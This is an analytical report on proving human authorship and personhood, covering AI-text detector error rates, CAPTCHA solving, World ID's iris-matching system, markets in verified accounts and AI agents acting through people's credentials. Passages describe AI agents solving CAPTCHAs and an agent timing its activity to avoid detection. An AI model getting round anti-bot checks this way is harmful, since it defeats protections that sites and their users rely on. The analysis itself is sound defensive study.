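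The best evidence of human authorship is probably what other people recorded at the time, such as a friend's copy of a message or an editor's dated emails. John Drewe's forged catalogue failed because another library held a genuine copy that he didn't know about. A writer who decides to lie only after she is accused can't put old messages on her friends' phones, but one who plans the fraud from the start can send them a chatbot's plot ideas as her own, month by month. These records therefore make cheating harder but don't rule it out.

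### Detectors

In *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles through five detection programs. All ten dated from 2022 or earlier, before generative AI was widely available, so an accurate program should have attributed almost none of their text to AI. The table gives the percentage of each article that each program attributed to AI.

| Program | Lowest | Highest | Average |
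|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Grammarly | 0% | 9% | 1.6% |
| ZeroGPT | 5% | 76% | 39% |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% | 100% | 87% |

The last two detectors are too unreliable to support an accusation. ZeroGPT rated an obituary of Joan Didion 66% AI. The results for the first three are encouraging but limited. The Guild tested no AI text, so a program that called everything human would have done as well as Pangram. The sample was only ten articles, and a program that wrongly flagged 26% of human articles would still get all ten right about one time in twenty. The articles were also news items and announcements, which may be easier to classify than literary fiction.

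In a later, harder test, Pangram flagged three of the prize's winning stories since 2012, including Nazir's, as at least partly AI-made, according to *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026). With five regional winners a year, that is three out of about 75. If the foundation was right to clear Nazir, at least one of those flags was a false alarm, which puts the false-alarm rate at about 1.3% or more.

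Rates like these matter when a prize screens its entries. Suppose AI wrote 5% of the 7,806 entries, or about 390, and a detector catches 90% of them, or 351. If the detector also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 human stories, that adds about 7 false positives, and 98% of the flagged stories are AI-made. If it wrongly flags 1 in 75, there are about 99 false positives, and the AI-made share falls to 78%. At 26%, the highest rate that is plausible given the Guild's ten articles, the share is 15%.

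Accusers can also rely on whichever detector gives the worst result. Schmidt asks in his post why Pangram flagged *Wild Horse Country* when two other detectors hadn't. As with watermark detectors, running more programs raises the chance of a false alarm. If five programs each wrongly flag 2% of human work, about one honest writer in ten could fail at least one of them. John Degen of the Canadian union complains in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that people now feed other writers' work into detectors and publicise any bad result. Kejera calls the programs biased against writers of "non-standard" English. Mutsaka reports that the accusation against Kundizeza led some people to ask whether critics were unfairly targeting Black authors.

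A cheat has an easier time, since he can check his text in private and, as Kherraz noted, repeated paraphrasing defeats many detectors. The Guild also expects detectors to become obsolete as models change, so a low error rate on older models is weak evidence that a detector will catch text from a newer one. Winston AI's *HUMN-1 Certification badge* describes a badge for websites that takes a few minutes to get. A badge like this, which depends on a public detector, therefore offers about as much protection as the solvent test, which van Meegeren passed by baking his paint.

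Authory (2024), a service that stores writers' published work, compares a writer's new articles with her old ones and certifies a consistent style. This is better because a forger has to match a particular person. But a model can imitate a writer if it has enough of her work, and an honest writer who changes her style may look like a fraud.

Experienced readers have no clear record of telling human writing from AI writing either. The Commonwealth judges picked Nazir's story, while its critics thought a machine had written it. One group was wrong, and the only evidence of which is the foundation's review of his drafts. Suspicion has also begun to change how people write. The Reuters Institute describes writers who add typos on purpose to look human, which a chatbot will also do if asked.

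By October 2026, publishers had cancelled several books over suspected AI text, according to the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers*. The Guild tells publishers never to cancel a book because of an accusation or an AI-detector score alone, and thinks doing so would breach the contract.

### What buyers will pay for

A forger gains from a false label only if buyers value the label. A 2025 Columbia Business School study, quoted in the newsletter thecreativefarm, found that the presence of AI-generated art can raise the perceived value of human-made work, and suggested that artists might protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI's. The political economist Krzysztof Pelc, quoted in the same newsletter, writes that people tend to prefer art they "believe" is human-made. If the preference depends on belief, a false label that nobody questions will earn as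 much as a true one.

These findings concern how people judge art when they know, or think they know, who made it. They don't show whether shoppers notice a small mark on a back cover or can tell a free badge from an audited one. Amna Khan, a consumer researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that the competing definitions are confusing people.

An online bookseller could test whether a "human-made" mark increases sales by showing it to a random half of the visitors to a book's page and hiding it from the rest. If 2% of visitors normally buy the book and the mark raises that to 2.2%, the shop would need roughly 80,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. For most books, it would have to pool results from many titles to reach that number.

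## Proof of personhood and the market in verified accounts

A bookseller who tested a "human-made" mark on 160,000 visitors would also need to know how many of them were people. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that programs generated more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. Websites have long used puzzles to keep programs out. Some now want a proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to one real person who has no other account in the system. Unlike a book label, which certifies a work, a proof of personhood certifies the person who opened the account. That person can then sell the account, rent it out or hand it to an AI agent.

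### Puzzles that machines learned to solve

A CAPTCHA is a short test that should be easy for people and hard for programs, such as typing out distorted letters or picking the pictures that contain a bus. It tests the visitor much as an assay tests metal.

Spammers got round CAPTCHAs by hiring people to solve them. By 2010 there was a market in reselling this labour for as little as $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, as Porcelli recounts. The spammer's program fills in a sign-up form, sends the puzzle to a worker and enters the answer that comes back. At that price, the CAPTCHAs for 10,000 email accounts cost $10. Making the puzzles harder doesn't help much, because a person is solving them.

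Programs then began solving the puzzles without human workers. One solves every challenge in reCAPTCHAv2, a widely used CAPTCHA, in no more attempts than a person needs. Researchers who tested seven solving services and six AI agents found puzzle-based defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail some tests that require a believable record of actions on a realistic page, but Porcelli cites a solver that works again within months of each new defence. Meanwhile, the puzzles have become harder for people.

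### One living person, one account

Even a perfect CAPTCHA would show only that a person was present at one moment. It wouldn't stop that person from opening a thousand accounts, a tactic computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A website that runs a poll, gives out free trials or bans abusive users needs a way to check that each account belongs to a different person.

Proof of personhood doesn't require knowing who the person is. Some countries mark voters' fingers with ink, which shows that someone has already voted but doesn't reveal their name. A passport identifies its holder, so a website that asks for one collects far more information than it needs. A passkey, a login secret stored on a device, proves that somebody controls the device. But as Birchall (2026) points out in *How to save the internet*, it can't prove that one person or machine isn't running thousands of accounts.

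In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set two requirements for a credential that proves its holder is a person. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one. The holder must be able to use it under a different pseudonym on each website, with no way for anyone to link the pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records. Adler and colleagues expect such credentials to withstand AI because AI systems can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

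### From an eye to a proof

The largest system of this kind is World ID. Alex Blania and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded its developer, Tools for Humanity, in 2019. World ID launched in 2023 as part of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, now called World, that gave tokens to people who signed up.

A new user installs an app and looks into an Orb, a sphere that photographs her face and irises. The Orb turns the iris pattern into a code of 12,800 digits. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, part of the project's white paper, explains the usual way to make such a code. Software compares many points of the iris with small wave patterns of different widths and angles. At each point it records in two binary digits how the texture lines up with the wave. It ignores how strong the texture is, so changes in lighting barely affect the code.

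Two photographs of the same eye never give exactly the same code, so the system measures the share of digits that differ and treats two codes as the same eye if that share falls below a set threshold. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their digits, as random strings would. When WorldDAO added heavy noise to a picture of an iris, less than 20% of the resulting code changed.

The next step is to compare the newcomer's code with the code of everyone already enrolled. Tools for Humanity originally did this on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. A database of millions of iris codes would attract hackers, and its owner could misuse it. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes how several organizations can make the comparison together without any of them seeing a code. The method, called multi-party computation, starts by splitting each secret into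 shares that are meaningless on their own. To hide the number 7, a computer can give 52 to one organization, 81 to another and 74 to a third. The three add up to 207, whose last two digits are 07, but any two organizations that combined their shares would learn nothing about the hidden number.

The current version of World's eye-matching system runs on computers belonging to the software firm Nethermind and three universities, in Germany, South Korea and California. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of them, and the system outputs only "match" or "no match", according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports up to 50 million comparisons a second. At that rate, checking both of a newcomer's eyes against 18 million people takes under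 a second.

If there is no match, World adds an entry for her to its register. The matching secret stays in the app on her phone. The company says it also sends her photographs to the phone and then deletes its own copies.

When a website requests proof, the app produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds the secret for one entry in the register without revealing which one. According to Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals*, an older guide for developers, the website also receives the type of credential and a number called a nullifier. The app calculates the nullifier from the user's secret and the purpose of the check. If a user tries to vote twice in the same poll, the website receives the same nullifier twice and rejects the second vote. A poll on another website gets a different number, so the two sites can't tell that the same person voted in both.

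World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, replaced the single-device ID with an account that people can use on several devices and recover if they lose one. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the new version also uses each nullifier only once.

World ID users can verify themselves with an Orb, a selfie or a government document, and each company that relies on World ID chooses which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*.

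### The arithmetic of false matches

The check can wrongly decide that a newcomer is somebody already enrolled. If N people are enrolled and each comparison has a probability f of a false match, the chance that it wrongly refuses her is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N·f when N·f is small.

If f is one in a billion and 18 million people are enrolled, a newcomer has a 1.8% chance of being refused. By then the system would already have turned away about N²f/2 people, or 162,000. With 8 billion enrolled, N·f is 8, so the approximation no longer holds, and the exact formula gives a 99.97% chance of refusal. A refused newcomer can't do much about it, because she can't enroll with different eyes.

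One way to reduce false matches is to refuse a person only if both eyes match the same earlier entry. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the false-match rate falls from f to f². But someone seeking a second account then gets through if the system fails to recognise at least one eye. The table applies this to three sets of single-eye error rates that WorldDAO gives. NEC is a Japanese technology company, and John Daugman is the Cambridge computer scientist who developed iris codes.

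| Source of the rates | False matches per comparison | Newcomer refused, 18 million enrolled, one matching eye is enough | Newcomer refused, 8 billion enrolled, both eyes must match | Returning cheat accepted, both eyes must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC's algorithm | 1 in 100 million | 30% | below 0.001% | 8.8% |
| Daugman's system | 1 in 9 million | 98% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| World's early cautious estimate | 1 in 1 million | almost 100% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

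WorldDAO concludes that the system needs the two-eye rule to enrol billions of people, and that the one-eye rule breaks down at a few million. Errors probably aren't fully independent, since one bad photograph session affects both eyes, so the true refusal rates would be higher than those in the fourth column. The figures in the last column don't grow with the number of people enrolled, but a cheat can try again. At 8.8% a visit, a cheat would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent visits, and somebody who squints on purpose might do better unless the Orb rejects the picture.

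A stricter threshold also reduces false matches. Daugman's *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* compares 632,500 iris images from a border-control programme in the Middle East, each with all the others. With reasonable thresholds, the false-match rate was below 1 in 200 billion. Even at exactly that rate, with 8 billion people enrolled, the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer would be only about 4% using one eye. But a stricter threshold makes the system miss more people who have enrolled before.

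### Other ways to count people

An issuer could rely on a government's records instead of eye scans. Every member state of the European Union must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, holding one set of identity data per person. Porcelli proposes to turn these wallets into proofs of personhood. Once per period, the wallet shows an issuer that it holds valid identity data. The user's browser then sends the issuer k disguised random numbers, which the issuer signs without being able to read them. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves k signed tokens, and uses one at each website the user visits. The website learns only that a trusted issuer vouched for somebody, and the issuer can't recognise its tokens when they are used.

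If a website accepts three issuers that each give out 30 tokens, one person can appear there as at most 90 visitors in a period. That limit holds only if issuers are honest and wallets give each person a single pseudonym with each issuer. Porcelli admits that today's wallets let people create several pseudonyms and delete them, so a person could collect another 30 tokens with each new pseudonym. The scheme also relies on governments. A government can cancel a dissident's identity data, and the tokens would not reveal whether it had issued data for people who don't exist. About 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues.

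Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving one credential per person. With five issuers, someone could hold five credentials, which is too few to run a bot network but enough to let her avoid an issuer she distrusts. They don't recommend a particular basis for enrolment and disagree among themselves about the merits of documents, biometrics and social networks.

In a vouching network, existing members confirm that a newcomer is real. This requires no eye scans or passports, but it depends on members knowing each other and seldom vouching for fakes. A few dishonest members can admit fake accounts, which can then be used to vouch for more fakes. One defence is to check the pattern of connections, since a cluster of fakes usually has few links to everybody else. AI personas that spend months making friends would weaken that defence. These networks are also small. Proof of Humanity,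 one of the best known, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

Because nobody can be in two places at once, another method has people gather in many towns at the same minute and gives each person one token before they leave. It requires no personal data, but each organiser has to count honestly, and people who are ill, working or far away miss out. Idena, a blockchain project, did something similar online by having all its members take a test at the same time. It had several thousand members in 2022. According to Porcelli, some members rented their keys to "puppeteers", who each controlled many people's accounts.

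### Faked eyes and compromised operators

Nobody seems to have published evidence that anyone enrolled in World with an artificial eye. Software errors could also allow false enrolments. The security firm Least Authority audited part of the project's cryptographic code and reported a missing check that would have allowed multiple sign-ups. The selfie level is probably easier to fool than the Orb, since Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly imitate the head movements used in live video checks.

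World also depends on the local operators who run the Orbs. In 2023 TechCrunch reported that hackers had installed password-stealing malware on some operators' devices. The operators' logins didn't require a second form of authentication, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. The company behind World denied that the hackers had reached sensitive biometric data. A dishonest operator can't invent an iris, but he could help send a real person's credential to somebody else's phone.

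The issuer could also be dishonest. Adler and colleagues note that it may know of weaknesses that let it create false credentials for its own use. Outsiders can't pick out the false ones because the credentials are anonymous, but an auditor could still apply something like the wine inspectors' volume audit. If an enrolment takes two minutes, an Orb operating for eight hours can enrol at most 240 people, so an auditor would have reason to investigate a record of 600.

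### Accounts for sale

Most of the known fraud involved scans of real people's eyes. In 2023 the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, where Worldcoin wasn't available, were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* notes that the BlockBeats report didn't establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked. Worldcoin told The Block it had found that somebody had paid people to look into an Orb, and that their World IDs had gone to a third party's app instead of their own.

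A World ID sold in this way is like a hallmark cut from an old dish and put on another piece, but it is easier to transfer. A person can't sell her iris, but the credential derived from it is a secret stored on a phone.

The company put the number of cases at "a few hundred". It had issued about 1.7 million credentials by then, so even 500 cases would be only 0.03% of them. But that figure includes only the sales the company noticed, and it has no reason to suspect a sale when a credential works normally. CoinGape's *Worldcoin Faces Singapore Probe Over Illicit Account Sales* reports that Singapore's deputy prime minister announced an investigation in September 2024 into seven people suspected of illicit trade in accounts and tokens.

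Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reports that in 2026 the pseudonymous cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified World accounts on sale for as little as $0.50. That is a sixtieth of the 2023 price, and less than the $1.37 that one shop in DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* charged for its cheapest Gmail accounts. But the two World prices may not be comparable. The screenshot comes from a critic of the project, and the cheapest accounts may have been selfie-level, already used or not genuine. Indicator's *How much does a TikTok account cost* found a similar problem with TikTok accounts, where nobody could verify how many had been sold.

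Even a false listing price helps show which frauds would be profitable. Suppose a verified account costs $30. A spammer who makes 10 cents from each account before moderators ban it would lose money at that price, and even at $0.50. A ticket tout who can resell a $100 seat for $180 would profit at either price. Proof of personhood is therefore better at stopping mass abuse that earns little per account than at protecting anything valuable. World has concentrated on tickets as well as spam. The musician Anderson .Paak reserved 1,000 tickets for verified humans and reportedly blocked more than 100,000 attempts by bots, according to Birchall. That shows the system kept out programs without credentials, but not whether touts had bought credentials.

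In 2023 World began replacing the fixed code that links an Orb session to a user's app with one that keeps changing, so that a buyer couldn't just send the seller a picture of the code. A buyer on a video call could presumably still show the seller each new code as it appeared.

The company also planned a way for people to recover a lost World ID. Recovery makes a bought account less valuable, because the seller can take it back. An account that earns a spammer $2 a month is worth $24 if he can keep it for a year, but only $2 if the seller is likely to reclaim it after a month. Adler and colleagues warn that if people can easily get a replacement, some will try to use it alongside the original, so the issuer has to revoke the old credential each time.

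Version 4.0 lets a company check that the same verified person is still present during a session, and World's Deep Face feature runs a face check at the time of use. A buyer would then need the original owner in front of a camera. Sellers could agree to stay available for a fee, as CAPTCHA workers did. But only the owner can pass an account's face check, whereas any worker can solve a CAPTCHA, so renting accounts on a large scale would become much harder to organise.

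### Regulators and business customers

Regulators have mainly objected to how World collects biometric data. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* lists bans or enforcement action in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. Some authorities have since lifted their restrictions, and Orbs now stand in shopping streets in Germany and the UK.

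Paying people in tokens to enrol may also have encouraged resale. Someone who enrols only for the money has no use for the credential afterwards and may be willing to sell it. Matt Moynahan, who runs the security firm GetReal Security, wrote that companies shouldn't authenticate their boardrooms on a network built by paying "a 19-year-old in Nairobi" $40 in tokens. His firm competes with World to protect companies from deepfakes, and not all of the 18 million enrolments fit his description.

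In 2026 World turned to business customers, and at an event in April it announced work with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and the investment firm VanEck. Tools for Humanity later laid off staff, introduced fees for applications that check World IDs, and planned to cut back in most of its markets. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company will concentrate on the United States, the UK, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The article puts World's users at 450 million, but the company's own figure is about 18 million, including roughly 1.1 million in North America.

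World ID for Zoom went on general release to business customers on 18 October 2026. World offers to put Orbs in clients' offices so that staff can enrol. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that two of the first partners, Pantera Capital and Bain Capital, have ties to buyers of World's token. Pantera led a $52.5 million token sale in July, and Bain's cryptocurrency arm joined it. Their early interest is therefore weak evidence of what other companies will pay for.

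An employer also needs to verify a different claim from the one the Orb was built to support. On a call about a payment, the finance department needs to know that the caller is the finance director. A proof of personhood establishes that the caller is a human with one World ID, which is also true of a human fraudster. The company still has to link each World ID to a name in its staff records, and the anonymity that protects a user on a public website then loses much of its use.

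World is also promoting its system to banks, with tools to check AI agents as well as people (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

### When an agent uses the account

In 2026 companies began selling personal AI agents that send email and make purchases through their users' own accounts. A user who has proved her personhood can give an agent her logins, and anyone who checks the account will still find that it belongs to one living person.

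Proof of personhood can accurately show that each account belongs to a different person, but readers may take it to mean that a person is writing. In a hypothetical forum, 100,000 verified members may each post up to 50 times a day. Nine in ten write their own posts and average two a day, for a total of 180,000. The other 10,000 let agents use the full allowance, for a total of 500,000. Agents then write 74% of the posts, although no member has more than one account.

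Porcelli's scheme deliberately allows delegation, and he explains that it can't tell a delegated token from a rented one. In both cases a program presents a valid token with the consent of the person it was issued to. The token doesn't record whether the program follows that person's wishes or a renter's. Adler and colleagues suggest that a dating site that forbids delegation could look for accounts that are active at all hours, but an agent can easily limit its activity to normal waking hours.

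The credential still limits how much one person can do. A fraudster who hands his only verified dating profile to an AI can deceive people, but he can't run 500 profiles at once. If the site bans him, he can't easily return under a new name. An auction site could detect that one person controls six agents bidding on the same lamp, without learning who the person is. Adler and colleagues argue that honest users would choose to link their agents to a credential, and that unlinked agents would then look suspicious. As with unsigned photographs, that suspicion is fair only once most honest people have a credential.

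A narrower check requires the person to approve each important act. In March 2026, World introduced AgentKit, a tool that lets agents act on behalf of verified humans. It is also working with Okta and the software company Vercel on ways to verify that a person approved certain actions by an AI system. If an agent tries to spend $900, the shop can require the agent's owner to approve the purchase, ideally with a face check that the agent can't perform. This shows that she agreed, though she may have tapped the button without reading the details. Approving every action would also be tiresome for the owner of an agent that sends 60 emails a day, so most of its actions would probably go unapproved.

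Other proposals would register the agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a design in which an owner registers an agent and authorises it to take particular actions between a start and an end time. A digital wallet carries out an action only if that authorisation is in force and the owner has not revoked it. The wallet first waits for a fixed delay, which presumably gives the owner time to object. The design prevents one agent from impersonating another, but relies on the cost of registration to discourage people from creating many new agents.

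That cost matters because agents are easy to copy. People can't duplicate themselves, so an issuer can count them by scanning their eyes or having them attend a meeting. An operator can run a thousand copies of an agent for little more than the cost of the computing. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) therefore concludes that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to agents, and that no current standard ensures that agents are independent of each other. It suggests that operators might vouch for their agents or put down a deposit for each.

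Without such a limit, fake accounts can produce much of the feedback in an open registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them. It flagged 92.6% of feedback on the Base blockchain and 96.3% on another, BSC, as coming from fake identities. On Base, feedback that claimed to include proof of payment was flagged just as often (713 of 770 records). These rates depend on the study's method of spotting fakes, but even if half the flags were wrong, nearly half of the feedback would be fake.

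*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person a single root credential and visibly binding every agent to the person it works for. Someone who deals with ten enthusiastic "customers" of an unknown supplier could then see that they all belong to one owner. But a supplier who can buy ten people's credentials on the market in accounts can bind one agent to each, and the register will show ten independent customers. Annett, Keagle and Giordano (2025), in *The Orb's Eye*, would go further and let people delegate a World ID only to agents that somebody has approved in advance and can audit. This would make a rented credential's use traceable, but an approving body would have to examine agents whose makers may update them every few weeks.
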